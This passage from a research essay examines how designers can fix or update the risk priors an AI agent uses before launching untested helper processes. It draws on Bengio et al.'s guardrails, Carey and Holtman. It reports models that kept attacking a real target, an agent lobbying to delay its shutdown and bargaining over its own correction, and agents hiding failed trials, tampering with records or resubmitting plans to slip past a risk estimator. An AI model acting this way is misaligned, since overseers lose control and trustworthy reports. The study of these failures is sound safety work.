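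Early in the incidents, the subjective and reasonable-agent standards probably agree. Anthropic says the models believed "arguably reasonably" that they were in a simulation. They had an explicit statement from the people running the test, and such tests often include realistic details. Anthropic has an interest in this reading, since it blames the incidents mainly on a faulty set-up, but it seems fair for the early stages.

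This argument becomes less convincing as evidence builds up. Suppose a reasonable agent began with a credence of 0.01 that the target was real and unprotected by any agreement. Evidence about five times as likely in that case as in a simulation would raise the credence to about 0.05. Discovering a working internet connection after being told there was none might account for much of that increase, although a good simulation could fake one.

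The two standards can give different results, as the case of Mythos 5 shows. If its written reasoning reflected its beliefs, it could have continued under the subjective standard. But a real computer in 2026 would also have shown a date in 2026, so the date was no evidence of a simulation. The model had probably relied on training data that ended earlier, and a competent agent would allow for the time that had passed since then. Anthropic thinks a human participant would likely have realized, from the lengths to which the model went, that this was no longer just an evaluation. If the standard is what such a person would have believed, continuing would have exceeded the limit.

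Comparing the model with other AIs gives a less definite answer. The internal model stopped when it saw that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 carried on. Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they don't show what a typical model would do.

Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that the target was real, so its mistake was of a different kind. In the two runs where it explained this away, the belief that mattered was that the company had agreed to be attacked. A limit on expected blame would have needed a credence about consent, not only one about whether the system was real. In the other two runs, either standard would have required the model to stop unless it had made the same assumption about consent. The higher-of-two rule would not help if both figures were about whether the system was real rather than whether the company had consented.

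A second model given the same prompt would not have helped at the start, since it would have begun from the same false statement. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the internet connection at the time, so the designers would have given the same wrong answer if asked.

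## Can designers fix the prior instead?

If designers choose the probabilities themselves before deployment, they don't need to measure the agent's beliefs or model a reasonable agent. In the helper example, they chose 0.40 as the probability that an untested helper ignores the stop command. The system could treat that figure as a prior and revise it as evidence comes in, or keep it constant. Both designs forbid the first untested launch, but they soon lead to different decisions.

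### A prior that learns and a number that does not

Suppose the designers treat the share of helpers that ignore the command as unknown, and describe their uncertainty with a Beta(2, 3) distribution. This works as if they had already seen two helpers ignore the command and three obey it, so the starting risk is 2/5, or 0.40. Engineers then send stop commands to untested helpers of the same kind in supervised trials. If the first n helpers all obey, the risk becomes

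2 / (5 + n)

After 20 clean stops the risk is 2/25, or 0.08. A stop test would still leave a risk of 0.01, so the expected blame of skipping it is 0.07, above the limit of 0.05. After 29 clean stops the risk is about 0.059 and the expected blame is about 0.049, so the agent may launch the next helper untested. If that thirtieth helper fails to stop on command, the risk rises to 3/35, or about 0.086, and the agent has to test again.

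The figure of 0.40 does not determine how quickly this happens. Many Beta distributions have the same average but represent different amounts of past experience:

| Prior | Starting risk | Clean stops before the agent may skip the test |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.2, 0.3) | 0.40 | 3 |
| Beta(2, 3) | 0.40 | 29 |
| Beta(20, 30) | 0.40 | 284 |

Designers who intend the system to learn must therefore choose both its initial beliefs and how much evidence it should take to change them.

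If nothing revises the 0.40, expected blame stays at 0.39 and the agent is never allowed to launch a helper untested, even after a thousand clean stops. For this decision, the fixed distribution is equivalent to the rule "run the stop test before every launch". It requires the same unnecessary tests of safe helpers, but nothing the agent reads, hides or argues can weaken it.

### The cautious theory

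The most developed proposals for an updated prior come from research on AI systems with built-in safety guarantees. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a research programme proposed by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Such a system has a world model that predicts the results of actions, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier, a program that checks proposed actions against the specification. In the helper example, the specification would rule out a helper that ignores the stop command, and the verifier would compare expected blame with the limit.

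Nobody yet knows whether this can work for powerful AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that neural networks are hard to prove safe, so most such approaches either avoid neural networks or differ significantly from how developers train leading models.

Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the verifier. They assume that the designers have a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability. A theory's posterior probability is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability of the observations under that theory. An action may be more dangerous under some theories than others, and nobody knows which theory is true.

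Bengio and colleagues explain their approach by imagining a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. If we average the members' estimates of harm, the others may outweigh the correct member. If we listen only to the most worried member, we never underestimate the danger, but one implausible fear can block everything. They therefore weight each member's worry by the plausibility of that member's theory. The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm.

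Suppose "harm" means that the helper has a fault the stop test would catch. Its probability is then the expected blame of skipping the test, and three theories about the helper might look like this:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper stops reliably | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| It stops late when it is writing a file | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| It rarely checks for the command | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

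The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.036, so an agent that used it could skip the test. The cautious theory, that the helper stops late when writing, gives a risk of 0.20, and an agent that used this theory would have to run the test.

If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process and the true theory has a prior above zero, this rule guarantees that, after enough data, the cautious theory never underestimates the danger. By then the true theory has become more probable than any other. The cautious theory's posterior is therefore no higher than the true theory's, but its product of posterior and predicted harm is at least as large, so it must predict at least as much harm. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed, so a designer cannot use it to decide when to trust the system.

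### A bound for dependent observations

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The posterior may therefore never settle on the true theory, but Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory's probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior value.

They consider 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. If that theory generates the data, this quantity never rises on average from one observation to the next. They compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. (Here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, not the difference in the blameworthiness formula.) Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

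The true theory's own product of posterior and predicted harm cannot exceed the largest product on the list. Dividing by the lowest value its posterior is likely to reach gives the bound:

true probability of harm ≤ (largest product of posterior and predicted harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory)

This holds at every moment and for every action at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose δ is 0.05, the true theory had a prior of 0.1, and the largest product is 0.0009. The bound is then 0.0009 / 0.005 = 0.18. That is above the limit of 0.05, so the agent must run the test. If the true theory had a prior of 0.01, the bound would be 1.8, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

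Even a bound of 0.18 required very reassuring evidence. With a prior of 0.1 and δ of 0.05, the bound is 200 times the largest product. If the system were almost certain of a theory in which only one helper in 1,000 had a fault, the bound would still be about 0.2. For the system to skip the test, it would need a theory in which the risk was below 1 in 4,000. Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound and acknowledge that it can be far above 1.

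They also propose a stricter rule for choosing which theories to use. The system ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any of the kept theories predicts, which cannot exceed 1. In the table above, an α of 0.5 keeps only the reliable theory and gives a risk of 0.01. An α of 0.05 also keeps the theory about writing files and gives 0.20, while an α of 0.004 keeps all three and gives 0.90.

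The guarantee holds only if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory. With a prior of 0.1 and δ of 0.05, α must be below 0.005, so the agent would have to act as if the risk were 0.90. An α of 0.05 gives a more moderate answer, but its guarantee has less than a 50% chance of holding.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the cautious theory and the ranking rule, but not the weak bound, in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions, each described by ten random features with values of 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features add to an action's average reward, and each actual reward varies randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but an explosion ends it early if a reward exceeds a threshold. The threshold is about equal to the average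 reward expected from the best action, so pursuing reward conflicts with staying safe.

A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a chosen cutoff. For comparison, the researchers included one guardrail that used the average risk across all the lists and another that was given the true list. They averaged the results over 10,000 games.

With α close to 0, the ranking rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. With values in between, it performed much like the ordinary average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on the cautious theory was about as restrictive as the ranking rule with a low α. The experiment shows that designers can make the machine safer by using a more cautious rule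 and accepting less reward, but it does not show that either new rule balances safety and reward better than the average does.

The theoretical guarantee was also weak. Each list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the ranking rule actually overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but most of those overestimates were for fairly safe actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion and α was large, the rule usually underestimated the danger.

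Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions when the cutoff was 0.1. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 turns would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A limit on expected blame has the same problem. If an agent launched 25 untested helpers, each with an independent 0.05 chance of a fault that the test would have caught, there would be a 72% chance that at least one had such a fault. Designers who want to limit the total have to lower the limit for each launch or set one for all launches combined.

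These conditions were favourable, because the true list was always among the 1,024 and a computer could calculate every posterior. Bengio and colleagues list calculating posteriors in realistic settings as an open problem. They also list excessive caution, since some theories fit any amount of data and still predict disaster. For example, no finite set of clean stops can rule out a fault that appears only on some later run. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help.

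### From the bound to a trained predictor

Later work replaces the list of theories with a model trained on a large body of text and data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but pursues no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability were too high.

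*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of how developers might train such a system. The predictor starts from a broad prior over causal models that favours short descriptions, and the developers train it to approximate the posterior given a fixed dataset. The dataset distinguishes what someone wrote from what is true. If a developer claimed in the release notes that the helper stops reliably, the dataset would record this as "the developer wrote that the helper stops reliably", and the predictor would have to estimate whether the claim was true.

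Their guardrail compares giving an answer with giving none, much as the blameworthiness formula compares an action with an alternative. But the guardrail measures the increase in the log-odds of harm, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Raising a risk from 0.01 to 0.06, which just reaches our limit, increases the log-odds by about 1.84. If that were the guardrail's threshold, it would let an answer raise a risk from 0.50 to about 0.86, although the expected blame would be about 0.36. It would also block an answer that raised a risk from 0.0001 to 0.0007, where the expected blame would be only about 0.0006. A designer could use the predictor's probabilities to calculate expected blame, but would have to replace the guardrail's rule.

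The main theorem concerns a different danger, which is that training might accidentally produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. It groups possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. The probability of getting a dangerous one is then at most

C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The 2026 paper argues that both should be small for harms that require many coordinated errors. In one illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns in conversations with each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this only as a rough guide to scale, since the errors of a real predictor would not be independent.

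This argument does not cover the helper example, because a single wrong probability is enough to let the agent skip the test. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, not by what is true, so it does not establish that the posterior reflects every hazard. Nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice, and the paper reports no experiment. LawZero, the research organisation of Bengio and many of his co-authors, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

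### When the prior leaves out the truth

The 2024 bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues use a coin example to show what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the designers allow only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The posterior probability of the 60% theory is about 0.98 whenever heads are ten ahead and about 0.02 whenever tails are ten ahead. Both leads keep recurring as the tosses continue, so the system alternates forever between near-certainty in two false theories.

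The Beta prior for the helper has a similar gap. It allows for every failure rate between 0 and 1, but assumes the rate is the same in every trial. Suppose helpers always obey when idle but ignore the command half the time when writing a file. If all 29 trials involved idle helpers, the system would estimate the risk at 0.059, but the real risk for a helper about to write a file would be 0.5. More trials with idle helpers would push the estimate even further below 0.5.

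When the true theory is missing from the prior and the observations are independent, the posterior settles on the theories that match the data most closely. Those theories may still be wrong about harm, because harm is often too rare to affect the match much.

Designers could try to include every possible theory in the prior. The predictor in the 2026 paper has a prior over causal models written in language, mathematics and code of any length, which Bengio and colleagues argue is general enough to include every known scientific theory. This makes it much more likely that the true theory is included, but adding theories reduces the prior that each one can have. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description halves its prior, a theory that takes 100 digits to describe has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and the weak bound would be useless for any realistic amount of evidence.

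Another response is to detect situations that the system cannot judge reliably. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that if the system gives a situation a probability of zero, its estimate of harm in that situation is undefined, and therefore proposes that the guardrail reject requests whose premise is too improbable. For example, a guardrail could refuse to launch a kind of helper that its world model considers almost impossible. This would not catch the fault in writing files, since nothing about such a launch would look unusual.

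### Mistakes in the program

Designers may also choose a sensible prior but implement it wrongly. Researchers had shown that an AI can have a reason to obey a shutdown command if it is uncertain what a person wants and learns from that person's instructions. Carey (2017) argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this reason may disappear if the AI's program contains an error.

In his basic game, an AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the AI value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI always takes the risky action, so the person loses 50 in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. The other 95% of games can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected result is negative whatever the person orders.

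A shutdown command does not help if the AI can choose whether to obey it, since the faulty AI sees no reason to. If the programmers instead force the AI to obey, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. The expected result is then 0.9. But if the AI can take a route that avoids the point where the command works, the faulty AI takes it, and the expected result is negative again.

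Carey's worked examples involve an error in the AI's goals. He says that a wrong prior could cause the same problems with only trivial changes, but does not work through a case. One is easy to construct for the helper. If a programmer reversed the labels and the system counted each failure as a clean stop, 29 failures in a row would reduce the estimated risk to 0.059, and the agent could stop testing.

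Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on as little of the program as possible, ideally one small, verified module. That favours the fixed distribution, because a programmer can implement it as a single check before every launch. His last game also applies here, because an agent could avoid the check by running the helper's code without formally launching a helper.

### Concepts that do not match

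A prior about "ignoring the stop command" is useful only if the system applies those words as the designers intended. Suppose that, when given the command, some helpers refuse new work but keep running. The designers would count this as ignoring the command, but a system that learned what "stop" means from software documentation might count it as obeying.

If five helpers in 30 trials responded this way and the other 25 shut down completely, the system would count 30 clean stops and compute a risk of 2/35, or 0.057, so the agent may skip the test. The designers, using the same prior and arithmetic, would count five failures and get a risk of 7/35, or 0.20.

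In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address this problem by assuming that, with enough varied data, the predictor will come to use words in their intended sense. They reason that a mistaken meaning would usually fail to fit some paraphrase, translation, measurement or contradiction in the data. They recommend testing this assumption, for example by checking whether the predictor answers consistently when a question is reworded. They also want the predictor to treat an ambiguous word as a source of uncertainty. If a system gave the looser meaning of "stop" only an even chance of being the intended one, it would average 0.057 and 0.20 to get about 0.13, which is high enough to require the test.

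They admit that the predictor may have internal representations that it cannot express in language. A prior stated in words does not cover those representations, so this method does not entirely avoid the difficulty of finding out what a model believes.

### Evidence the agent selects

Updating the prior also gives the agent a reason to influence the evidence. Suppose the agent runs the trials itself, one helper in five ignores the command, and the agent reports only the successes. After 36 trials with seven failures, the estimated risk would be 9/41, or 0.22, if the agent reported every trial. Because it reports only the 29 successes, the estimate is 0.059. An agent could get the same result without hiding anything by testing only the simplest helpers.

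The weak bound does not require random trials. In the bandit game, the agent chose its own actions, and each theory described how it chose them. But the bound fails if none of the theories correctly describes how the agent selects evidence. For example, a Beta prior that simply counts reported stops includes no theory in which the agent hides failures.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a closely related problem in the 2024 paper. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit equally well, so no amount of data will favour the right one. If someone falsifies a record, the data start to favour the theory about records. With a small enough α, the ranking rule is likely to keep both theories until that happens. An agent that counts tampering as harm could then avoid the first instance of tampering. This protects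 the records only if the designers thought to include tampering in their definition of harm.

The 2026 design separates the predictor from the consequences of its answers. Developers train it on a fixed dataset, and anything that happens after deployment can enter only the dataset for a later round of training. An agent using the helper system could not lower the risk estimate during a job, although it might still influence the evidence for the next version. The paper requires that nobody select the data adversarially, but leaves it to others to work out how to prevent this.

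Even with honest evidence, an agent can search for plans whose risk the system happens to underestimate. Suppose skipping the test has a true expected blame of 0.09, and each new description of the plan gets an estimate with an independent, normally distributed error (standard deviation 0.02). A single description has about a 2% chance of getting an estimate below 0.05. If the agent submits 100, the chance that at least one gets through is about 90%. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce this risk, as would applying the highest estimate to every version of the same plan.

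### Choosing a distribution that is known to be false

So far we have assumed that designers want the prior to be accurate. They might instead choose 0.40 while believing the real risk is closer to 0.20, because they want the agent to be careful. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent that shows why it can be useful for a system to act on something its designers know to be untrue.

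Holtman's simulated agent runs a car factory. It earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. When people press a button to end petrol production, the value of a petrol car changes to −2. They would normally press it after six steps, but the agent can make nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for a delay. Without a correction, the agent lobbies, and when its lobbying is effective enough, people never press the button during the factory's 25 steps.

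One remedy is to adjust the rewards by hand. In one set of simulations, the lobbying stopped when electric cars were worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Holtman's better remedy is a correction that the agent calculates. When people press the button, the agent receives the value it would have expected if they had not pressed it, minus the value it expects from then on. The timing of the press then makes no difference to its total. In the simulations, the agent made petrol cars until the press and electric cars afterwards, however effective its lobbying could have been.

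This agent plans much as if nobody will ever press the button. Holtman warns that saying it believes this is not quite right, because its calculations include an exact prediction of the press, which affects its choices in some unusual cases. Its world model is accurate, and the correction changes only what it values. His agent therefore shows that acting as if something false were true can be safe, and that designers can achieve this without making the agent's predictions false.

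Designers have the same choice with the helper. If they think the risk is 0.20 but want the agent to behave as it would with 0.40, they can keep 0.20 and lower the limit on expected blame. This is usually better, because overstating one option's risk can make another option seem less blameworthy than it is. Suppose there is no time for a test, and the agent must choose between the new helper, with a real risk of 0.20, and an old one with a risk of 0.30. With accurate figures, using the old helper has an expected blame of 0.10, which exceeds the limit. If the designers have inflated the new helper's risk to 0.40, using the old one has an expected blame of zero.

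Holtman's simulations also show that designers must keep the agent from changing what they set. His agent normally protects its own reward function, because it judges future versions of itself by its present goals. But when offered free petrol cars in return for removing the correction, it refused four and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change, it required 5,006 cars. Holtman notes that a very large penalty would create other problems, such as making the agent give in to implausible threats. An agent that gains from untested launches might similarly try to change the designers' prior, so designers should store the prior where the agent cannot edit it.

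### What designers can check in advance

Despite these problems, people can examine a designer-fixed prior before the agent acts, which they can't do with the other two standards. An auditor can see that Beta(2, 3) permits untested launches after 29 clean stops and ask whether 29 is enough. If one helper in five ignores the command, the chance that the first 29 all obey is 0.8²⁹, or about 0.0015. If one in ten does, which is still too many to skip the test, the chance is about 0.047. An auditor who finds that too high can ask for a stronger prior.

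A designer can run this calculation without knowing what the agent believes. A separate program can count the trials and apply the limit, so the agent's overconfidence, role-play or selective reasoning does not affect the number. Every copy of the agent that uses the same records gets the same answer.

This works best for evidence that a program can count. The release notes are harder to use, because someone has to judge how much likelier a warning in them would be if the helper had the fault. A warning that would be three times as likely raises the risk from 0.40 to 0.67, while one that would be equally likely either way leaves it at 0.40. Designers cannot make that judgement in advance for every document the agent might read, so they would have to leave it to a model. They would then again need a way to decide what a reasonable reader would conclude.

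A richer prior is also harder to inspect. Two numbers and a counting rule are easy to check, but they leave out the possibility that a helper's behaviour depends on what it is doing. A prior over every possible causal model includes that possibility. An auditor can still read the rule that assigns its probabilities, but nobody could work out what that rule implies about a particular helper. The auditor would have to query the trained predictor and then test its outputs as they would any other model's.
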